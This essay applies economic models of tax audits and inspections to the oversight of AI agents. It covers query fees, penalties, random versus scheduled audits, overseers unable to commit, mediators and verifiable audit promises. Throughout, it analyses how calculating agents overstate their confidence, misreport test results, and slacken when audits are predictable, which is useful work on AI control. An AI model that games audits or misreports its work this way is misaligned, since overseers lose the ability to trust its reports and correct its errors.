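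Their argument matters more for queries than for taxes, because an honest agent is sometimes wrong and is penalised for it. If it minds a loss of 50 as much as a calculating agent would mind a loss of 100, its cut-off moves from 0.9 to 0.95 and it asks questions that the overseer would rather not answer. An agent that likes risk would ask too few questions. Becker thought that criminals liked risk because, in estimates for seven felonies in the United States, offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment.

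Audit errors weaken deterrence, whether they let the guilty escape or punish the innocent. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a guilty person escapes with probability ε₁ after detection, and the authorities wrongly punish an innocent person with probability ε₂. If the detection probability is a and the fine is F, guilt raises the average fine by only (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)aF. Wrongful punishment also discourages people from useful activities that might expose them to it.

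For an agent that can ask instead of acting, this discouragement is the bigger effect. Suppose that, under the rule with a 10% audit probability and a penalty of 50, audits misjudge one in ten right actions and one in ten wrong ones. An agent that is certain of its action then expects to lose 0.1 × 50 × 0.1 = 0.5 by acting, which equals the query fee, so an agent with any doubt will query. An overseer that knows how often its audits err can restore the cut-off of 0.9 by lowering the penalty to about 28.

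Duncan and Nolan (2019), in *Disputes, debt, and equity*, find that random audits can stop being optimal when audits are unreliable. In their model, the borrower is risk-averse and may end up in a dispute with the lender over what an audit found. The best contracts then limit penalties and avoid random audits, even though the lender could commit to them. If audits reveal little about true income, the ordinary debt contract is best again. Rare audits need heavy penalties to deter lying, but a mistaken audit could then impose a heavy penalty on an honest borrower.

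Finally, if every error carries the maximum penalty, the agent has no reason to prefer a small error to a large one. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about kidnappers, who need a reason not to also kill their victims. They also note that people may think a very high penalty for a minor act is unfair.

### Which confident reports to audit

In the running example, the overseer has to audit both reports of 0.9 or more and actions taken without a report. If all of these bring the same reward, it should audit them at the same rate. If it audited 10% of reports between 0.9 and 0.99 but only 2% of reports above 0.99, perhaps because the higher reports seemed safer, doubtful agents would all report more than 0.99.

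Audit rates should differ only if the rewards do. Suppose a report of 0.99 or more earns 1.1 instead of 1. With a penalty of 50, the overseer can keep these reports honest by auditing 30% of them and 10% of other confident reports. An agent then gains by claiming 0.99 only if its belief is at least that high. Audits become more frequent as reported confidence rises because the agent profits from overstating it. The tax office's audits become less frequent as declared wealth rises, since a taxpayer profits from declaring too little.

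A single audit rate doesn't deter every agent equally. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies people who misreport to get a favourable decision and who differ in how much they lose if an audit exposes them. As a uniform audit rate rises, the people with least to lose are the last to be deterred, and deterring everyone is optimal only if audits cost almost nothing. Among agents that can query the overseer, those with slight doubts have least to lose, because an audit will probably find that they were right. If an agent with a belief of 0.89 acts without querying, the overseer is only 0.05 worse off than with a query, so failing to deter a few such agents does little harm.

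Whether tolerating them saves money depends on how common each belief is. It saves nothing when beliefs are spread evenly, as in the example, because a lower audit rate leads to more unassisted actions. With a penalty of 50, audits therefore stay at 2% of tasks.

When an agent handles several kinds of task, the overseer may do better to concentrate its audits on some of them. In one case of its model, *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* finds that the tax office should audit a class of firms either often enough to fully deter evasion or not at all, because less frequent audits use up money without deterring anyone. An overseer might likewise audit deletions of customer records at the full deterrent rate and not audit corrections of typing errors.

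The theory of law enforcement also suggests how to set the fee. Polinsky and Shavell observe that the authorities can persuade offenders to turn themselves in by setting the fine for doing so just below the average fine they would otherwise face. A query fee works like that reduced fine. A fee of 0.5 equals the average penalty for an agent with a belief of 0.9, so an agent with more doubt does better by asking. Offenders who report early also let the authorities limit the harm, for instance from an oil spill, and a query can prevent the error altogether.

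The penalty can be much smaller if an audit can show that the agent had doubts when it acted. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a fine for storing chemicals in a substandard tank can be lower than a fine for a spill, because the tank may never rupture. If an agent's working notes reliably revealed its belief, a penalty of 5 for acting on a belief below 0.9 would be enough at a 10% audit rate, whereas a penalty for errors would have to be 50. An agent with a belief of 0.95 would never incur the smaller penalty.

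When audits show only whether the action was right, the overseer can protect honest agents by paying them, much as Border and Sobel's tax office refunds honest taxpayers. Suppose it drops the query fee, so that a query and an unaudited action both earn 1. If an audit finds that an action was right, the agent gets a bonus of 0.5. If the action was wrong, the agent loses 4.5. These are the amounts by which the overseer itself is better or worse off than it would have been with a query. Compared with asking, acting alone brings the agent an average of

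a(0.5p − 4.5(1 − p)) = a(5p − 4.5),

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.9. The audit probability a affects the size of the incentive but not the cut-off, so the overseer needn't raise the penalty when it audits less. An agent with a belief of 0.97 therefore loses by pretending to be unsure, and one with a belief of 0.6 loses by pretending to be confident, even though the audit never reveals what either of them believed.

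With audits on one action in ten, an honest agent with a belief of 0.95 gains 0.025 per task from acting alone, whereas it lost an average of 0.25 under the rule with a fee and a penalty of 50. But the incentives are weak. An agent with a belief of 0.6 loses an average of 0.15 by acting instead of asking, and only 0.015 if the overseer audits one action in a hundred. A calculating agent would respond to either amount, but the smaller one might be too small to affect training. Multiplying the bonus and the penalty by ten leaves the cut-off at 0.9 and makes the difference ten times as large, provided the training process doesn't scale it back down.

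## An inspector who comes back: predictable and random timing

An AI agent may do hundreds of tasks for the same overseer, which gives the overseer two tools that a tax office with a single return doesn't have. The overseer can use the agent's past reports to set the chance of an audit today, and can reward or penalize the agent through how it treats the agent in the future. The overseer also has to choose when to audit, because an agent that can predict the next audit may be careful just before it and careless the rest of the time.

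### Ten tasks until the next audit

Suppose the running example has a query fee of 0.5 and a penalty of 50, and an audit covers only the current task. One overseer audits every tenth task if the agent does it alone, and the agent knows this. Another has a 10% chance of auditing any task the agent does alone.

Under the fixed schedule, the agent never queries on the first nine tasks, because acting alone earns 1 at no risk. On the tenth task an audit is certain, so the agent's cut-off is 1 − 0.5/50 = 0.99 and it queries almost every time. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the overseer averages about −0.17 per task before audit costs. Under the random rule, the cut-off is 0.9 on every task and the overseer averages 0.55. Lowering the penalty to 5 would correct the cut-off on the tenth task, but the agent would still never query on the first nine.

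Fixed schedules work better if an audit can uncover earlier carelessness. Suppose the agent maintains a program and stops testing its changes, and the next audit may reveal this. A distant penalty has less force, either because the agent is impatient or because later work may cover its tracks. If each task of delay removes 10% of the force, an audit ten tasks away has 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of the force of an immediate one. With a 10% chance of an audit at each coming task, the average force is

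0.1 × 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.1) × 0.9² + … = 0.09/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.47.

| Schedule | Force just after an audit | Force one task before the next scheduled audit |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten tasks | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Every seven tasks | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 10% chance at each task | 0.47 | 0.47 (no schedule) |

A fixed schedule is weakest just after an audit. To match the random rule at that point, the overseer would have to audit every seven tasks, over 40% more often.

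The random rule deters more because the force of a penalty falls quickly over the first few tasks of delay and more slowly after that. An even chance of an audit one task away or nineteen tasks away has an average force of 0.52, compared with 0.35 for a certain audit after ten, although the average wait is the same. The overseer can't use this two-date schedule, though, because an agent that got past the first date would know the audit was still eighteen tasks away. If the chance of an audit is the same at every task, the agent never knows that it is safe.

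### Deterring carelessness and gathering information

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality persists until a shock arrives, and the firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely after the shock. There are no fines, but the firm cares about its reputation, and each inspection reveals its true quality to the public. The regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance.

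The firm keeps up full effort if and only if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r+λ)T)] ≥ q,

where E denotes an average, T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future, λ is the rate at which shocks arrive, and q rises with the cost of effort. The left side is a continuous version of the force in the table. A fixed schedule that just meets this condition after one inspection exceeds it for the rest of the cycle, which wastes money. Inspections at a constant random rate can meet it exactly all the time, so they are the cheapest way to sustain effort. A very impatient regulator is an exception. If its own discount rate is above r + λ, it gains so much from postponing the cost that fixed dates are cheaper.

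The regulator may also want the information for its own sake, for instance to steer pupils towards good schools. It learns little from a second inspection right after the first, because quality has had no time to change, so fixed dates are best if information is the main purpose. When both purposes matter, the best policy can be to leave a firm alone for a set time after each inspection, then inspect it with some probability on a set date, and if it isn't inspected then, inspect it at random at a constant rate. A regulator with many firms can do this with two lists. It keeps each recently inspected firm on the first list for the set time, then inspects some of these firms and moves the rest to the second list, from which it picks firms at random.

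Fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, because the regulator would then inspect often for the information alone, and those inspections are enough to keep the firm working. Random inspections work better when effort is costly for the firm. They also work better when quality changes quickly, because a firm could clean up just before a known date.

American nursing homes show how much predictability can matter. Their inspections are unannounced but roughly annual, and 74% come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that homes put in less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approached. Patients' death rates rose when effort fell, and vice versa. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* also reports that nearly all of the homes' responses to an inspection disappeared as soon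 as it ended.

Gandhi and colleagues then fitted a model to their data. In its simulations, unpredictable timing raised the number of lives inspections saved by 10% without any extra inspections, but left the regulator with 2.7% less information in an average week. Perfectly regular dates cut the number of lives saved by 12.9%. These figures depend on the model, but the drop in effort after inspections appears directly in staffing and care records.

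### Work that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown

The best timing also depends on the job. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle consider an agent on a long project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Work makes breakthroughs more likely and breakdowns less likely, but the agent can secretly shirk. The principal commits to a schedule of inspections and fires the agent if one reveals shirking. The principal wants the cheapest schedule that keeps the agent working until the project ends.

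Suppose first that the work produces breakthroughs, and that each task has a 10% chance of success if the agent works and no chance if it shirks. An agent that shirks will certainly still be on the project at an audit ten tasks away, so it faces the full threat. An agent that works has only a 35% chance of still being there, because it will probably have succeeded by then. The overseer expects honest work, so it expects to carry out only 0.35 audits on average. The gamble between one task and nineteen would raise that to 0.52 without increasing the threat to a shirking agent, so fixed dates are best.

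Now suppose the work prevents breakdowns, with a 10% chance of one at each task if the agent shirks and none if it works. An honest agent will reach the audit, so the overseer carries out one audit whichever date it picks. But a shirking agent has only a 35% chance of reaching an audit fixed for ten tasks away. It has little reason to fear being fired then, because a breakdown will probably have already ended the project. The gamble raises its chance of facing an audit to 52%, so random timing deters it more with the same number of audits. As before, the chance of an audit has to be constant, or the agent could relax once an early date had passed.

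In Ball and Knoepfle's model, the best policy for this kind of work is to inspect at random times, at a constant average rate, provided inspections always detect past shirking. For one of their illustrative sets of values, the total cost of the best fixed schedule, calculated from their formulas, is about 32% higher than that of random inspections.

Ball and Knoepfle also question how widely the earlier case for randomness applies. If shirking doesn't change how long the project lasts, and inspections always detect it, fixed and random timing are equally good. In Varas and colleagues' model, later effort can restore quality, so the regulator may never discover an earlier lapse. Ball and Knoepfle show that random inspections also become attractive in their own model if evidence of shirking disappears quickly once the agent returns to work, because an agent who knew the inspection date could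 shirk and then resume work just before it.

Inspections that miss some shirking have the opposite effect. An agent that has just passed one would probably pass another soon afterwards, so the principal should space them out. Fixed dates can then be best even for preventing breakdowns, unless shirking makes a breakdown much more likely. In that case, the best policy is a period without inspections followed by random ones, much like Varas and colleagues' mixture.

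An agent whose job is to avoid rare errors, such as one that manages customer records, fits the breakdown case. Shirking here means acting alone when it should have asked, and the overseer should audit it at random. An agent that searches for the cause of a software fault is closer to the breakthrough case, and scheduled reviews suit it better. However, Ball and Knoepfle's argument for random timing requires that a serious error end the agent's job. If the agent keeps working after an error, the prospect of a distant audit still deters it, and the choice between random and scheduled audits depends more on how long evidence lasts. A complete log makes a late audit as revealing as an early one, although an overseer that can check only a few entries should still pick them at random.

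### When a run of good reports leads to an audit

In the running example, an agent that follows the 0.9 cut-off acts alone on one task in five. If its beliefs on different tasks are unrelated, it will act alone on any given three consecutive tasks only 0.8% of the time. The overseer could treat such a run as suspicious and audit the next task. But an agent that knew this could query on every third task to reset the count.

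Ravikumar and Zhang (2011), in *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, derive a rule of this kind that the taxpayer can't profitably manipulate. Every taxpayer starts with a low income and may move permanently to a high one. The tax office wants to give taxpayers a promised level of well-being at the lowest cost. Taxpayers dislike risk, so keeping their consumption steady would be cheapest, but someone whose income has risen can keep reporting a low one. Ravikumar and Zhang compare this to a worker who finds a job and continues to claim unemployment benefits.

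At first the office deters this without audits, by making the terms worse the longer someone reports a low income. The worse terms also apply to anyone who reports a rise late, so a person whose income goes up loses by waiting to report it. But honest people who are still poor also see their consumption fall, and supporting them this unevenly costs the office more than steady payments would.

The extra cost is tiny at first and grows with the length of the run. Eventually someone who has just become rich is no better off than someone who is still poor. The office can't worsen the terms for late reports any further relative to those for the poor, because people would then turn down the higher income. At that point, after a fixed time N, the office moves the taxpayer into a pool that it audits at random at a constant rate.

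If the audit finds a low income, the office improves the taxpayer's terms and a new cycle begins with another audit-free period. Audits sometimes misclassify a poor person as rich. That person is punished and stays in the pool.

The cycle arises because an audit costs the same whenever it happens, while its benefit grows as the terms worsen, because the office can then undo more. Just after an audit there is little to undo, so the office does better to wait. Cheaper audits make N smaller, but the office eventually audits however much they cost.

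This depends on income being persistent. If each period's income were unrelated to the last, the extra cost wouldn't grow with the length of the run, and there would be no reason for a cycle. The audit errors matter too, because with perfect audits and unlimited penalties the office could rely on Becker's rare, heavy punishments instead.

For an AI agent, a long run of confident reports corresponds to the low-income reports. The model fits best when doubt persists, for example when a programming job moves into code the agent doesn't understand and every later task is affected. It fits poorly when the doubts in each task are unrelated to those in other tasks, as in the running example.

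How often inspectors visit can itself be a reward or a penalty. Varas and colleagues note that British inspectors visited inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five. Schools find inspections burdensome, so a longer gap may reward good performance. But in their model, the same pattern can arise simply because information about weak schools is more valuable.

### An agent that starts afresh

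The threat of later restrictions is weak if the agent is impatient. Suppose the overseer can't impose a penalty of 50, so it requires an agent caught in an error to query on every task for a while. Acting alone on one task in five saves the agent an average of at most 0.1 per task in fees, so the restriction would have to last at least 500 tasks to match the penalty. If the agent values each later task 1% less than the one before, even a permanent restriction is equivalent to a penalty of at most 10.

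In the models of Ravikumar and Zhang, Varas and colleagues, and Ball and Knoepfle, the agent cares about its future and knows how long ago it was last inspected. An AI agent that is reset after each task may do neither.

An agent's forgetting earlier tasks can help the overseer. If the agent can't tell which task it is on, an audit of every tenth task looks to it like a 10% chance of an audit each time, so its cut-off is 0.9 even under the fixed schedule. But a date, a task number or a reviewer's comment in a file could reveal the schedule.

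An agent that cares only about the current task is harder to deter, because neither the promise of a quiet period nor the threat of a restriction affects what it does. Ravikumar and Zhang's audit-free period would be especially risky with such an agent, because only the prospect of worse terms later keeps taxpayers honest during it. If the agent knew it was in such a period, it would never make a query that carried a fee. The overseer therefore has to make the audit affect the reward for the audited task. During training, it can do this even when the audit comes late, by waiting for the result before calculating the reward.

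## An overseer who cannot bind itself to audit

The audit rules so far all require the overseer to commit to its audits in advance. Without that commitment, the overseer would rather skip an audit once the agent has acted, and an agent that expects this won't be deterred by the announced rate. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) therefore models auditing without announced rates.

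The running example needs one change to show how much honesty remains when the overseer cannot bind itself to audit. Until now, audits came too late to undo an error. The overseer would gain nothing from them and never carry one out, so the agent would never ask. Suppose instead that an audit costs 0.5 and lets the overseer reverse any error it finds, recovering the full loss of 5. The overseer still fixes the fee and the penalty in advance, but decides afterwards whether to audit.

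### Where the example settles

The overseer will now audit willingly only if at least 10% of the actions taken without a query are wrong, because an audit costs 0.5, which is 10% of 5.

An agent that follows the overseer's preferred cut-off of 0.9 makes few errors. When it acts without asking, its belief averages 0.95, so an audit recovers only 0.25 on average, too little for the overseer to want one. But without audits, the agent stops asking. A quarter of its actions then go wrong, an audit recovers 1.25 on average, and the overseer wants to audit everything. With a penalty of 50, auditing everything would make the agent ask whenever its belief was below 0.99, and audits would again recover too little to be worthwhile.

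The way out of this circle is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. If the agent acts alone above a cut-off p*, and beliefs are spread evenly, a share (1 − p*)/2 of those actions is wrong. This share equals 10% when p* is 0.8. (It makes no difference here whether beliefs start at 0.5, as before, or at 0.) The agent will choose a cut-off of 0.8 if the average penalty at that belief equals the fee:

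a × 50 × 0.2 = 0.5,

which gives an audit rate of 5%, half the rate that an overseer able to bind itself would choose.

The overseer averages 0.5 per task in this equilibrium, compared with 0.545 if it could bind itself to audit. It would also get 0.5 by answering a query on every task, so it gains nothing from letting the agent work alone.

The two repairs that worked earlier, a larger penalty and a smaller fee, now fail.

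| Fee f | Penalty F | Cut-off if bound to audit 10% | Cut-off if not bound | Audit rate if not bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 1% |

The error rate at which auditing becomes worthwhile depends only on what the overseer itself gains and loses by auditing, which neither the fee nor the penalty changes. A harsher penalty makes the agent more careful at first, but with fewer errors to find, the overseer audits less, until the agent is as careless as before.

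It is more useful to change how much of the damage an audit can reverse. If the overseer could reverse only half of it, 20% of the audited actions would need to be wrong to justify auditing, and the agent's cut-off would fall to 0.6. Keeping deleted records recoverable for a week would therefore make the agent more honest, because the overseer would have more reason to audit. Similarly, in one model in Crescenzi's *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification* (2013), a lender that can't commit to checks makes a larger loan than one that can, and the size of the loan serves as the commitment.

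### Cheating and audit rates in the economic models

Graetz and his co-authors have the taxpayer report before the tax office decides whether to audit. In the earlier tax example, where half of the people own 20 and half own 100, catching a rich person who claimed to own 20 brings in an extra 80. An audit costs 10, so audits of low claims break even when one claim in eight is false, which happens when one rich person in seven lies. Rich people are indifferent between lying and honesty when the office audits half of the low claims, the same rate a committed office would choose. The office nets about 37.1 per taxpayer, compared with 37.5 for a committed office.

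The tax office keeps the fines, so a larger fine makes audits worthwhile even when fewer people cheat, but an overseer receives nothing when it lowers an AI agent's reward.

If audits cost too much, or too few people have anything to hide, the office never audits and everyone willing to cheat does so. In the running example, this happens when an audit costs more than 1.25.

Graetz and colleagues also include *habitual compliers*, who report truthfully whatever the incentives. According to Caltech's account of the research, the share of strategic taxpayers affects neither the number of audits nor the number of lies. If half of the rich people in the example were habitually honest, the others would lie twice as often.

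Something similar happens with AI agents. Suppose half of them are honest and always follow the 0.9 cut-off, and the overseer can't tell them from the calculating ones. The honest agents' good work makes audits less rewarding, so the overseer audits about 4% of unqueried actions instead of 5%, and the calculating agents lower their cut-off from 0.8 to about 0.76. The overseer still averages 0.5 per task. It gains from the honest agents only when they make up more than about 94% of the total. Above that share, the overseer stops auditing and the calculating agents never query.

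When there are many levels of income, the tax office's best reply depends on the report. *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) finds that the office puts less effort into checking higher reported incomes, and that people with higher true incomes under-report by less. The pattern reverses across groups, and those with better opportunities to earn a high income, such as people in a lucrative profession, under-report more and get more attention from the office.

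In Khalil's *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997), the principal audits more often when it can't commit to auditing. Only the agent knows its production cost. A low-cost agent sometimes claims that its cost is high, and the principal audits some of the high-cost claims at random. Neither type of agent makes extra profit from its private knowledge, but the principal has to put up with some false claims, and it orders more from a high-cost agent than it would if it knew the true cost.

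An overseer that cannot commit therefore audits half as often in the running example, equally often in the two-income tax example, and more often in Khalil's model. In each case, the audit rate must leave somebody indifferent between honesty and lying, so it depends on how attractive the lie is. An AI agent at the new cut-off of 0.8 is wrong twice as often as one at 0.9, so half as many audits are enough to make it indifferent. A rich taxpayer who lies saves 40 whether or not the office can commit, so the audit rate stays the same. In Khalil's model, an agent that overstates its cost gains on every unit it produces, so the larger order makes lying more tempting. This probably explains the extra audits.

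Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, fitted a model in which the agency cannot commit to an audit policy to records from INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes. They estimate that committing to audit only firms that report less than a threshold would raise revenue by about 5%. The gain is small because the agency was already collecting more than 80% of the theoretical maximum.

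### Giving the audits to someone else

An overseer that lacks a reason to audit can delegate the job to someone who has one. In Melumad and Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* (1989), the government can make binding promises about the totals of its audit policy but not about how it divides the audits among taxpayers, because the public can't verify the division. If the government appoints a manager and ties the manager's pay to the totals, it can do as well as a government that can commit to the whole policy.

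In the running example, a simpler scheme pays a review team 10 for every error it finds. The team bears the 0.5 cost of each audit, so it is willing to audit when 5% of unqueried actions are wrong. That is the error rate at a cut-off of 0.9, and the equilibrium moves to that cut-off, with an audit rate of 10%. The team breaks even on average, and the overseer recovers the full 0.545. The scheme works because the team gains twice as much from finding an error as the overseer does.

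This still relies on a promise, since the overseer now has to keep paying 10 for something worth 5 to it. But a wage contract is easier to enforce than an audit rate, because a court can count the errors found but would struggle to establish whether someone picked one action in ten at random.

Paying by results can also lead auditors to check the wrong reports. Di Porto and colleagues consider the best policy for a tax office that can commit to one in advance. The office audits reports below a threshold often enough that nobody cheats there, and never audits the rest. Auditors who earn a share of the evasion they uncover would skip the honest reports below the threshold and audit those above it, where the cheats are, while auditors who earn nothing extra would do no work. The Italian data were consistent with auditors trying to catch as many cheats as possible, regardless of the amounts.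 The model suggests that rewarding auditors for each cheat they catch may serve the agency better than rewarding them for the sums they recover.

The auditor may also side with the party it audits. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be completely useless, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud don't make audits by such an auditor worthwhile. They conclude that there is a case for independent external auditors. The developer's own review team, or an AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent, should raise the same worry.

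### A go-between who keeps the reports secret

Once the overseer learns that an agent is confident and honest, it no longer wants to audit. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, addresses this by placing a mediator between the two sides. The agent confidentially reports its costs, which only it knows, to the mediator, who then draws a contract at random, with probabilities that depend on the report. The principal, here the overseer, sees the contract but not the report.

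The working version, Pollrich's *Mediated Audits* (2015), shows that the best scheme needs at most one contract for each type of agent, plus one shared contract that comes with a recommendation to audit. The mediator puts enough low-cost agents under the shared contract for their penalties to cover the cost of the audits, so the principal follows the recommendation willingly. Audits are worth using only if the penalty is above a threshold. Pollrich also argues that earlier studies of commitment, including Khalil's and Melumad and Mookherjee's, left out mediators and similar arrangements. Some of the benefit they attribute to independent auditors may come from that omission.

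A version of this idea works in the running example. A program receives the agent's reports and passes on only part of the information to the overseer. It turns nearly all reports below 0.9 into queries, but lets a few of these doubtful actions go ahead and sends them to the overseer for audit. It mixes in one in ten of the confident actions, so that the batch contains four confident actions for every doubtful one. Confident actions are wrong 5% of the time and doubtful ones 30%, so 10% of the batch is wrong. The overseer can't tell the two kinds apart, and this error rate is just high enough to make it willing to audit the whole batch.

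An agent that admits doubt loses the usual fee of 0.5 whether or not the program lets it act. An agent that claims confidence faces a 10% chance of an audit with a penalty of 50. The agent's cut-off is therefore 0.9, and the overseer averages 0.545, the same as if it could bind itself to audit.

This approach relies on audits that can reverse errors, because the program lets some doubtful actions through by design. It also fails if the overseer reads the reports, because the overseer would then skip auditing the actions the agent reported being confident about. A developer that runs both the program and the audits would have to block its own access to the reports, and the agent would have to believe that it had done so.

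### Reputation, and an auditor of unknown skill

Some economists doubt that the problem is serious for an organisation that expects to be around for years. *Audits as Signals* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) assumes that an enforcement office can commit, because what it does today tells people what to expect tomorrow. The running example gives this argument some support. Skipping the audits would leave the overseer better off by 0.005 per task until agents noticed, and losing their trust would then leave it worse off by 0.045 per task. A patient overseer would therefore keep auditing if agents noticed a lapse reasonably soon.

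In the model in *Signaling with Audits* (2014), taxpayers don't know whether they face a strong tax office, which can uncover hidden income, or a weak one, which can't. The paper shows when a weak office can copy a strong one so well that everybody tells the truth to both. The amount a caught liar has to pay, including the evaded tax, must be at least the tax at stake divided by the probability that the office is strong, and at most the cost of an audit divided by the probability that the office is weak.

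If the tax at stake is 6, an audit costs 2.5 and taxpayers think the office is strong with probability 80%, the charge must be between 7.5 and 12.5. Below 7.5, rich people gain by lying even if the office audits every low claim, because one audit in five finds nothing. Above 12.5, a strong office gains by auditing a little less, letting rich people lie and collecting the charge from those it catches.

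An overseer whose reviewers can't reliably spot errors could likewise make up for their lack of skill if the agent is uncertain how capable they are. But this doesn't make up for a lack of commitment, because the weak office has to keep paying for audits that it knows will reveal nothing, so it is even more tempted to stop than a strong one. The upper limit also comes from the office's interest in collecting penalties, which an AI overseer doesn't share.

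### When a promise adds nothing

In some settings the overseer doesn't need to commit. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) studies people who can prove some of what they know. In its main example, a dean has one job to give to a department. Every department wants it, and each may have evidence about the person it would hire. The dean could announce in advance how the evidence will affect the decision, or could look at the evidence first and then choose the department that seems best. The paper proves that both methods give the dean the same result, and that making the decision partly random doesn't improve it.

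To see why, suppose several departments show the dean the same evidence, so the dean treats them all as average. A department better than average would like to stand out, but it has no proof, and a promise from the dean can't create any. A department worse than average may be hiding something. The only reward the dean could promise for revealing it is a better chance of the job, but the dean wants the information in order to give that department a smaller chance.

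A coding agent that can show a complete set of passed tests is in a similar position. The overseer lets it proceed when the tests are convincing and otherwise has it wait for an answer. The overseer prefers each of these choices at the time it makes them, so it doesn't have to announce them in advance.

The result requires that the evidence be genuine, that each person's information be unrelated to everyone else's, and that all possible types of a given person rank the outcomes in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. The dean's problem also rules out separate payments. The running example differs because the agent can't prove its belief and the overseer can reward an admission of doubt with something other than permission to act. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that their method also finds the best rule for certain models of costly verification, but warn that not all of their results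 apply to such models.

### Promises that someone could check

If a promise is needed, somebody has to be able to tell whether the overseer has kept it. This is easy under a deterministic rule, because if the overseer has promised to audit every action of a certain kind, one missing audit shows that it has broken the promise.

A random rule is much harder to police, because any single action might have gone unaudited by chance. If the overseer has promised to audit 10% of unqueried actions, an honest one would still skip 44 in a row about 1% of the time. At a promised rate of 1%, the equivalent run is about 460 actions long. An overseer that halves its rate is even harder to catch than one that stops auditing, since telling 5% from 10% takes a few hundred actions. Rare audits with heavy penalties save money, but they also make it easier for the overseer to break its promise undetected.

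Even a correct total proves little, because the overseer may have picked the quickest cases and claimed to have picked them at random. Pollrich adds that the effort put into an audit may be impossible to observe.

A developer of AI agents can commit itself to auditing in several ways, one of which is to automate the audits. According to Caltech, the closest the American tax authority came to commitment in the 1980s was a computer that compared tax returns with the forms employers had filed. Everyone knew that a mismatch would lead to an audit, so there was no point in declaring less than the employer had reported. A developer could have a program draw actions at random and start each audit without anyone's approval. This takes almost no extra effort during a training run, because the program that calculates the rewards fixes the audit rule for the whole run.

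An outsider can't rely on automation alone, since the developer can switch the program off. But the developer can make the random draw checkable by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret number that will drive it before the work begins, and revealing the number afterwards. Anyone with the list of actions can then work out which ones the program should have selected, and a single missing audit exposes a breach, just as under a deterministic rule. The number stays secret until the agent has acted, so the agent can't use it to predict its audits. This verifies which actions were selected, but not how carefully each audit was done. To test that, someone would have to plant known errors and count how many the auditors found.

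A developer could also publish its audit rate. An agent could then verify that the developer had promised that rate, and the developer would have a reputation to lose. But verifying that the developer keeps to the rate requires access to the audit records. Publishing the share of audits that find errors would be of limited use. Kotowski and colleagues point out that a share of zero may mean that the auditors have deterred everyone or that they are incompetent, and that higher shares are just as ambiguous.

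Outside auditors can inspect the records and test the reviewers, which an agent can't do. The agent might be able to check a signed statement from the auditors that the audits took place. But the statement is credible only if the auditors don't depend on the developer's goodwill, and the agent can't check that directly.

The rule with a bonus and no query fee needs fewer of these arrangements. Its cut-off is 0.9 at any audit rate above zero, so the agent only needs to believe that some audits happen, whatever the rate. The overseer would still have to bind itself to a few audits, because at that cut-off auditing leaves it worse off than not auditing.

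Most agents can't count audits themselves. An agent that starts each task without memory can't observe a run of unaudited actions, and it knows about audits only from its training and from documents the developer gives it. A developer that wanted to deceive the agent could write a false audit rate into its instructions. The agent could guard against this only if it could verify the outside auditor's signature with a tool the developer didn't control.

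## One auditor and many reporters

A developer may run thousands of agents and employ only a handful of people to check their work. Time spent auditing one agent can't be spent on another, so even unrelated agents affect each other's chance of being audited. If most of them exaggerate at once, each faces little risk of an audit. An audit budget that is large enough when every agent is honest may therefore be too small to deter exaggeration once it is widespread.

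### Making every lie equally unprofitable

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this problem with welfare claims and loan applications in mind. Each agent has a true type, which it knows, and claims to be of some type k. The claim brings it a payment, pay(k). The overseer audits the claim with probability p(k), an audit always reveals the truth, and a liar who is caught loses pen(k), which is at least as large as the payment. On average, a false claim of k is worth

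pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k).

Suppose a developer's coding agents each report whether their code passed few, most or all of the required tests. The three claims earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, with penalties of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 if they are false. An audit reruns the tests, so it is as exact as the model assumes.

If one lie were worth more than the others, every liar would choose it, and the overseer would be auditing the other claims more than it needed to. It should therefore make all the tempting lies worth the same amount, u, by setting

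p(k) = (pay(k) − u)/pen(k).

An agent tells the truth if its honest reward is above u and lies if it is below u. The liars are always the agents with the least to report, so the overseer never needs to audit the lowest claim.

| Value of a lie, u | Audit rate for "most" | Audit rate for "all" | Who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 44% | Nobody, if indifferent agents are honest |
| 1.5 | 14% | 33% | Agents whose code passed few tests |
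| 2.5 | 0% | 11% | Agents whose code passed few or most tests |

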